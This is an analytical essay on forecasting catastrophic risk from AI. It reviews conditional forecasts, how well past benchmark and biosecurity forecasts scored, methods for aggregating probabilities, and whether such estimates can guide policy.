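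For the smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the public's median probability was 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. Experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these chances by the experts' 62% gives overall chances of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

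Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transportation accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The 62% figure therefore mostly reflects accidents and misuse, and is weak evidence about whether AI will escape human control.

The panel's median expert also gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states in the top ten to stay at about two.

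Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count, because both models had already been released. A forecaster who had planned to revise her estimate after such a restriction would have had to decide whether to follow the question's wording or its purpose.

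The institute now also collects conditional forecasts from AI models, asking them in its weekly *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) how the risk would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The models' accuracy on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) lists conditional forecasting among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

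### A condition that came true early

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and a 1.5% chance if AI matched a top team of virologists on a specialist test by early 2026. AI matched such a team on the test years before most participants expected it to.

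OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, though most participants had expected AI to do so only after 2030. TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) reported that human-caused pandemics could now be five times more likely than a year earlier.

The specialists' two figures imply a fivefold increase, but the early result was also evidence about the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a specialist thought an AI that passed would be either broadly skilled, with a risk of 2%, or merely good at such tests, with a risk of 0.5%. If she thought the first twice as likely as the second, her forecast conditional on a pass would be 1.5%. If a model then passed years early but seemed modest in other ways, she could reasonably conclude that it was merely good at such tests and put the risk at 0.5%.

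The forecasts also depended on safeguards. In another scenario, in which AI gave many non-specialists dangerous skills, the specialists' median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

### Whether people revise as they said they would

A later survey suggests that forecasters did not adopt the 1.5% estimate. Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* surveyed 77 superforecasters and specialists after o3's result was public. Their median for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, under a slightly wider definition that also counted $1 trillion in damage. The respondents were not necessarily the same people as before, and some may not have known about the result or may have assumed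 that safeguards would work. Still, if forecasters had generally responded to the test as the earlier specialists said they would, the median should have been higher.

The second survey also gives more direct evidence, because people answered it before and after a surprising result. In a randomized trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models and the internet and others with the internet alone. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group to complete the main tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

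Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again. After learning the results, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The fall makes sense because the forecasters as a group associated greater success in such trials with greater risk. For example, if a future trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without it, their median would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

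This is only a partial test of whether people keep to their conditional forecasts. Parry and colleagues compare group medians and count who moved up or down, but do not compare each person's revision with the one that person had predicted. Leaving an estimate unchanged can also be reasonable. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best had the least reason to revise their estimates, and eight of them did not. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's predictions as well as the results.

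Conditional forecasts leave room for reinterpretation because people imagine different events when they read the same question. In the 2023 project, one skeptic noted that METR might find the three dangerous abilities, "but only barely". If that happened, he could reasonably revise his estimate by less than someone who had imagined a more alarming result. But a person determined not to change her mind could say the same of almost any result. Forecasters can limit this by stating in advance how they would revise their estimates after a weak result and after a strong one.

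McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, as their questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters revise their views as they expected to. Many forecasters will probably have to lower their estimates slightly, because most of the warning signs they considered were unlikely to appear by 2030, and each one that doesn't appear should make them a little less worried.

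## How past forecasts have scored

Most of the warning signs in those conditional forecasts have deadlines around 2030, but the deadlines for many simpler AI forecasts have already passed. Their results show how well people predicted AI's abilities and in which direction they usually erred.

### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's near-term questions on AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons had answers. That September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reported that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

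The groups differed more on AI. The table gives the probability that each assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

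Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The Olympiad result alone favors the experts by a likelihood ratio of 8.6 / 2.3, or 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives 65, but the combined evidence is much weaker than that because all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models.

The experts may have done better on AI because they expected faster change than the superforecasters did, rather than because they had special insight into AI. Experts also expected faster change in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual price of $7.50.

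Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

On these questions, the institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so the forecasters' accuracy favors neither high nor low estimates of that risk. With only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, the institute could easily have missed a modest relationship. More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

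### Progress since 2025

Newer forecasts have mostly erred in the same direction, by underestimating AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts, including Todd's own as a member of the LEAP panel, with 18 months of results. In 2025 Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected slower progress than he did. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

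Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, were also too low. Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but AI reached 53% a year before that deadline. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only a quarter of LEAP's superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the benchmark's hard problems by 2030.

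In April and May 2026, LEAP participants forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would report by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published this figure on May 8, before the survey closed. With more than seven months left in the year, the model had already passed the public's median forecast and nearly reached the other two.

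Specialists who follow these measurements were surprised too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at year-end was 24 hours. In February, after METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and she guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours. Her original forecast may never be scored properly, because METR has too few long tasks to measure such horizons reliably.

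The largest error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts' median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Less than two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

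One in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen, so a single such event doesn't prove the forecast wrong. The problem is that so many forecasts missed in the same direction. Todd suggests two reasons for his own errors. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. Suppose a model's odds of solving a problem grow tenfold each year. A score of 2% would become 17%, then 67%, then 95%. Someone who saw the first 15-point rise and expected it to repeat each year would forecast 32% and then 47%.

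Company leaders were among the few who overestimated the pace of progress. Todd estimates that what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. He chose which forecasts to review, so we can't tell from his article how common each kind of error was. But the misses on FrontierMath and the Millennium problem are too large to attribute to his selection.

### Forecasts that were accurate or too high

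People who already expected rapid progress did better. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and an AI newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

| Measure | Before | Median forecast | Result |
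|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
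| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the seven questions, 77% of these ranges contained it, so the participants who gave them had a reasonable sense of their own uncertainty. They did worst on revenue, where only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

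Part of the revenue error arose because the starting figure was OpenAI's revenue from several months earlier. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that, the fastest growth many participants assumed, gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

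Forecasters underestimated how quickly companies would pay for AI, but generally not how quickly it would change society. Most expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and Todd finds that they were right. Epoch AI's participants expected public concern to grow much more than it did, and some predicted a surge as AI disrupted the job market.

Forecasts about dangerous abilities have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's participants gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high" in 2025, and it did. But the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues overestimated how well novices with AI would do in the laboratory.

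Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant. A year of benchmark results therefore did little to settle the disagreement about timelines. Some people expect a long wait because they doubt that high scores translate into useful work, so rapid progress on benchmarks does not surprise them.

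### The grading of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project measures how fast events are moving relative to its *AI 2027* scenario. If the scenario put an event twelve months away and it took sixteen, the pace would be 75%. In August 2026 the group estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. If progress continued at 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60%.

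The earlier *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gave about 65%. Some of the rise may come from changes in method. In August the group dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including a clear miss in which the scenario forecast 85% on SWE-bench Verified and the best score was 74.5%. The group also dropped its predictions about computing power for late 2025, most of which had been on pace, so the net effect of the changes is unclear.

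The measured pace of progress also depends on how the predictions are weighted and which version of the forecast is used for comparison. In the first grading, progress was at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace when each category of prediction had equal weight, and at 75% or 84% when each individual prediction did. The group preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. For METR's time horizon at 80% success, progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's model, but 66% of the pace on the group's original published graph, which contained an error.

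People who grade their own forecasts make these choices after seeing the results, and they have a reputation to protect. The AI Futures Project lessens the problem by publishing its calculations and openly discussing its mistakes. Its largest numerical error was about public attention, though it now wonders whether it chose a poor measure. In the scenario, China's government also consolidated the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the group believes it would have heard if that had happened.

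An outside grader has less stake in the result but still has to decide what counts as success. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the major predictions of a 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. An "on track" rating is itself a forecast, so most of the predictions are still unresolved. The scorecard specifies in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to adjust the standard later.

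### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts, and on short-term questions they are roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters on questions drawn from statistical records and prediction markets. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extended the trend in scores and projected parity for November 2026, so parity came a few months early.

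Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from superforecasters working largely alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, but the institute also acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age.

The market questions are also weak evidence that the AI systems have judgment of their own, because forecasters could see a recent market price for each question and score fairly well by repeating it. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests, although the superforecasters' median and a system from the company Cassi AI came close.

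Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running new contests between people and AI. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, its score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the AI team's probability and p is the human professionals'. A score of zero is a tie. The AI team's average was −20 in the second quarter of 2025, which means it gave the actual outcomes probabilities roughly 18% lower than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the average was −1.25, and Wilson reports −0.26 for the summer, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places.

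Metaculus's spring contest used questions that resolved within months, so its results are little evidence of how well anyone can forecast for 2100. AI forecasters also do poorly on AI progress, which Alexander notes they have underestimated every year, as have the best human forecasters. This evidence suggests that replacing people with AI would not remove the most consistent error in the record.

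### From faster progress to higher risk

Repeated underestimates are a reason to expect dangerous abilities sooner, but the right correction depends on the forecast. Someone starting from the LEAP panel's benchmark forecasts should probably move them earlier. The original dates in *AI 2027*, however, were somewhat too early according to the August grading. Some forecasters have already corrected themselves. Todd thinks he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts since then have been more accurate. Moving those forecasts earlier again would count the same evidence twice.

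Earlier forecast dates for advanced AI can greatly increase a ten-year estimate of catastrophe but may have little effect on an estimate for the century. The skeptics in the 2023 follow-up to the XPT already thought it 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly every field by 2100, yet they put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12%. If all of that risk came from futures with such AI, becoming certain that it will arrive by 2100 would raise their estimate only to 0.13% (0.12% / 0.9).

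The effect would be larger if early arrival left too little time to prepare or gave AI many more years to cause harm. Rapid progress on benchmarks weakens the case for the skeptics' view that humans would remain the main force determining the future until about 2450. The lack of large effects on employment and GDP lends that view some support, though AI has had only a few years to produce them.

Nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes, and the next XPT results will not provide much of one. The superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, and the AI experts gave 0.35%. If no such catastrophe happens, the superforecasters will have assigned the correct outcome a 99.99% probability and the experts 99.65%, a likelihood ratio of 1.003. The evidence would favor the superforecasters by ten to one only after nearly 700 independent questions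 of this kind had all resolved without a catastrophe.

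## Combining the evidence and stating what remains uncertain

Track records cannot yet show whose estimate of catastrophe deserves the most trust, so people often combine several estimates into one. The method they choose can change the result several-fold.

### Three averages of five answers

Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is 13.2% and their median, the middle answer, is 5%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 2.2%. Calculating it means converting each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplying the five odds, taking the fifth root and converting the result back to a probability.

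| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 13.2% | 5% | 2.2% |
| Lowest answer falls to 0.0001% | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| Highest answer rises to 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 3.4% |

The mean of the probabilities is the right choice if one of the five forecasters understands the problem correctly and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* supports this with an example of two experts who answer 1% and 10%. The geometric mean of their odds gives about 3.2%, and the mean of their probabilities is 5.5%. If there were 200 such questions and each expert was right about a different 100, about 11 of the 200 events would happen, which is 5.5%.

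The geometric mean of odds suits forecasters who are all estimating the same quantity and make random errors. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that such errors push a simple average toward 50%, because the probability scale is compressed at its ends. Suppose the evidence supports 1%, but one forecaster makes the odds ten times too high and answers 9.2%, while another makes them ten times too low and answers 0.1%. The simple average is 4.6%, while the geometric mean of odds is 1%. However, one overconfident forecaster can dominate the geometric mean, and a single answer of zero makes it zero.

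The median protects against careless or exaggerated answers. But it would still be 5% if the two highest answers both rose to 99%, so it is a poor guide to how much harm to expect.

Past accuracy does not settle whether to combine forecasts with the mean or the geometric mean of odds. The geometric mean of odds has often done best on short-range geopolitical questions, but *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) notes that a weighted mean frequently beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit past data. For AI catastrophe, the case for the mean is stronger. The skeptics and the worried forecasters who debated for eight weeks in 2023 hardly converged, which suggests that their disagreement reflects rival views of the world and not just random errors.

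### Counting the same evidence twice

Averaging cancels errors only if people make different ones. Suppose n forecasters have errors of similar size, and r is the correlation between any two of them. Their average is then about as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. If r is 0.1, a hundred forecasters are worth about nine independent ones. If r is 0.5, they are worth two, and recruiting thousands more would barely help.

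Errors in forecasts about AI are probably highly correlated. The AI Futures group and Tom Davidson both moved toward earlier dates after reading the same METR assessment of Anthropic. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues showed participants histograms of one another's answers before asking for revisions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, warn that the XPT's published medians could now serve as an anchor. Later estimates might then converge without new evidence.

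Double counting can cause larger errors when a forecaster updates on other people's opinions. Suppose she puts a risk at 5% and reads a report that triples her odds, raising her estimate to 14%. Two colleagues who read the same report have also tripled their odds. If she treats their reactions as two more pieces of evidence and triples her odds twice more, she reaches 59%. Her colleagues' reactions are some evidence that she read the report correctly, but they add no new information about AI. To avoid the mistake, she would have to trace each opinion back to its sources and count each source once.

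The opposite error is to average opinions that rest on separate evidence. Suppose two people start at 10%, and each learns something different that halves the odds. Both now estimate 5.3%, so their average is also 5.3%. Someone who knew both facts would halve the odds twice and estimate 2.7%.

### A combined estimate

Estimating the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 can show how timing and conditional risk fit together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the average economist gives a 14% chance that AI progress by 2030 will most closely match a rapid scenario, and a 61% chance that it will most closely match either a moderate or a rapid one, which implies 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow.

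It would be a mistake to use the 23% for rapid progress in LEAP's first paper as one of these weights, because it was a forecast of how panelists would vote. A commenter under titotal's article on that mistake points out that LEAP's slow scenario is already ambitious, with household robots that can load a dishwasher by the end of 2030. Respondents pick the closest scenario, so the weight on slow progress also has to cover worlds in which AI stalls well short of that.

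The other inputs are assumptions. The chance of AGI by 2050 is 10% after slow progress, 50% after moderate progress and 100% after rapid progress. The chance of catastrophe by 2050 is 5% if AGI arrives by then and 0.5%, from less capable AI, if it doesn't.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Chance of AGI by 2050 | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2050 | 0.95% | 2.75% | 5% |
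| Weight × chance of catastrophe | 0.37% | 1.29% | 0.70% |

The bottom row adds up to a 2.4% chance of the catastrophe, and the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 41%. Both are close to the LEAP experts' figures of 2% and about 40%. This agreement does not confirm the assumptions, since many other combinations would fit equally well.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matters most.

| Change | Chance of catastrophe by 2050 |
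|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Slow progress is certain | 1.0% |
| Rapid progress is certain | 5.0% |
| Risk if AGI arrives is 1% | 0.7% |
| Risk if AGI arrives is 25% | 10.6% |
| Risk without AGI is 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Risk without AGI is 2% | 3.2% |

The estimate is five times higher if rapid progress is certain than if slow progress is certain. It is 15 times higher if the risk once AGI arrives is 25% rather than 1%, and informed people's views of that risk differ at least that widely. Economic forecasts show a similar pattern. In the working paper with the same title as the institute's report, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) find that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they differ over what highly capable AI would do, and less over how soon it will come.

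Timing matters more when the deadline is nearer. Forecasters could reasonably put the chance of AGI by 2031 anywhere from 2% to 80%. That 40-fold range is wider than the 25-fold range for the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives.

### Checking two panels against each other

Before combining two estimates, it helps to check whether they could both be right. The Delphi specialists gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities will cause at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by late 2030. LEAP asked about any AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. LEAP's threshold for deaths is far lower and its question covers every kind of AI risk, so its figure should be higher.

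The Forecasting Research Institute reports a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031, but this assumes that one happens by 2050. The overall chance is therefore lower, at about 16% for experts and 17.5% for superforecasters. This makes the narrower catastrophe look more probable than the broader one.

Differences in definition could explain this. The Delphi scale covered ten kinds of harm, and its top level included a total surveillance state and a global collapse of democracy, neither of which has to involve 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The two questions also treat slow losses differently. LEAP asked about an event, while the Delphi specialists estimated how likely each level of harm was to occur from a risk "over the next 5 years", according to MIT FutureTech, which led the study. Some specialists may therefore have added up the losses from many small incidents. Even under slow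 progress, the LEAP experts' forecasts for cybercrime imply total losses of at least $155 billion from 2026 to 2030, if losses never fall from one year to the next. AI will not have caused all of those losses, but someone who added them up this way could reach $100 billion without any single disaster.

Another difference is that the Delphi figure is a mean, while LEAP's figures are medians. If five specialists answered 2%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 65%, their mean would be 21.4% but their median would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues say that their specialists disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so a similar gap between mean and median is likely.

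The format of the Delphi question may also have raised the estimates. A specialist who had no idea and spread her probability evenly over the five levels of harm would give catastrophe 20%. Specialists rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so 120 of the 272 rated dangerous capabilities, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be especially concerned. The 21.5% estimate also assumes no new safeguards. With pragmatic safeguards, the estimate was 12%, below LEAP's 16%.

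Any one of these differences might be large enough to remove the conflict, and the published results don't show which one did. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that is a weak test, since any figure above about 2% is within a factor of ten of 21.5%. Asking one group of people both questions would be a much better test. Until someone does that, an average of 21.5% and 16% would not be a valid answer to either question.

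### Whether any such number is fit for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use these numbers at all. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they argue that a government must be able to justify restrictions to those harmed by them, such as companies that benefit from openly released AI models. They see three ways to convince a skeptic that a probability is sound and argue that each fails for extinction from AI.

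**Induction** generalizes from past cases. An insurer can price a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a slightly different set of drivers might change the price by 20%. The right comparisons are less obvious for geopolitical events. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can learn nothing from the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

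Deduction starts from a trusted theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilization, but physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. The unknowns about AI concern technology and government, and no comparable theory exists for either.

Accepting an estimate based on subjective judgment requires a skeptic to trust the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an ordinary record cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred. Luck on the other 99 hides the difference, so it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably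 who is better under a logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

Those huge numbers depend on the mix of questions. If the two forecasters faced only one-in-a-million events, the cautious one would answer 1% every time. If 1% were correct, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no events in 300 independent questions, so a few hundred questions without an event would reveal the exaggeration. A contest of rare events could therefore test this skill. The skill might not carry over to AI, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts on that point remain strong.

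They also see no reason why pooling should help if most forecasters share the same biases. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, says that pooling turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number".

The best reply is that a government cannot avoid relying on a probability, because inaction is also a decision. Suppose a precaution costs $5 billion and would prevent one in ten of the catastrophes that might otherwise happen, each costing $10 trillion. It pays for itself if the probability of catastrophe is above

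cost / (loss × share prevented) = 5 / (10,000 × 0.1) = 0.5%.

A government that rejects a precaution because of its cost is acting as if the probability of catastrophe were too low to justify the expense. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, argue that people who work on existential risk can't decide which dangers to address first, or when reducing one risk is worth increasing another, without quantifying the risks.

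This reply establishes less than it seems to. At most, a decision shows whether a government puts the probability above or below 0.5%. It may not show even that, because officials might reject the precaution if they doubt it would work. Needing a number also doesn't make the available numbers reliable. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that influenza research causes a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

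The reply also doesn't address legitimacy. An official may need a private estimate to set priorities, but that estimate may not justify restricting other people. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. But if AI is dangerous, leaving it unrestricted exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, so allowing it needs justification too.

Their policy advice is open to the same challenge. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the essay asks how they can be confident of this if the risk is so hard to estimate. They recommend policies that fit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader adds that such policies should also help if the risk is high.

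Another reader objects that policymakers need to know how much a given measure would change the risk, and a p(doom) doesn't measure that. One can imagine the asteroid risk if nobody did anything, but AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. This objection is sound, and it also applies to the 0.5% calculation, which used an assumed share of catastrophes prevented.

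### Separating evidence from ignorance

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. One side of the six certainly has a star, so belief in a star is 1/6.
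- **Plausibility** is what remains after removing the evidence against it. Two sides are certainly blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- **Probability**, estimated from the sides you have seen, is 1/3.

Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and probability is C / (C + N). An expert who knows the subject well and thinks catastrophe unlikely might be at [0.25, 0.75, 0], and one who knows almost nothing might be at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], but both give a probability of 25%.

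The same method allows another reading of the 2023 debate, in which the worried group began at 25% and the skeptics at 0.1%. The two groups could have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the skeptics were at [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group at [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then have disagreed about the case against catastrophe and about how much anyone knows. This is only a mathematical possibility. Lohn thinks the groups' actual arguments point to different beliefs, and nobody asked them the extra question that would settle it.

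Combining such views is harder. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each view is ignorance, the combined belief in catastrophe rises to 32%, and its plausibility is 100% because neither expert has evidence against it. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the result depends on how the experts' conflict is treated. Dempster's rule removes the conflicting part and rescales the remainder, giving a belief and a plausibility of 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, giving a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

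The 4.2% is lower than either expert's answer because the calculation starts from 50% and so counts an answer of 15% or 20% as evidence against catastrophe. That starting point is hard to defend for a rare disaster. If both experts had started from 1%, and separate evidence had raised one to 15% and the other to 20%, Bayes' rule would combine their answers into 81%.

These rules all assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works like the geometric mean. It combines the views [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], where the third number is ignorance, into [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], leaving ignorance unchanged. Dempster's rule would cut ignorance to about 0.5, as though the second expert had added new information.

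Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that belief and plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. These measures also don't determine what anyone should do. A plausibility as alarming as 99.7% may mean only that nobody has evidence against the outcome. The simplest and most useful part of the proposal is asking anyone who states a probability how strong the evidence is on each side.

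### Decisions that need no single number

People who disagree about a probability can still agree on what to do. The $5 billion precaution breaks even if the risk of the $10 trillion catastrophe is 0.5%. Someone who puts that risk at 1% expects the precaution to save $10 billion, and someone who puts it at 10% expects it to save $100 billion. Both should support the precaution, and they don't need to settle which estimate is right first.

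Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% expects savings of only $1 billion and should oppose it. But if she allows a 10% chance that her argument is flawed, and puts the risk at 5% in that case, her overall estimate is 0.59%, which is just enough that she should support it.

A precaution that costs $50 billion and works equally well breaks even at a 5% probability of catastrophe. It is worth funding if the probability is 10% but not if it is 1%, so better forecasts would be worth paying for, as would better evidence about how well the precaution works. If the $5 billion measure prevented only one catastrophe in a hundred, it would also break even at 5%, and the two people who had agreed to support it would disagree.
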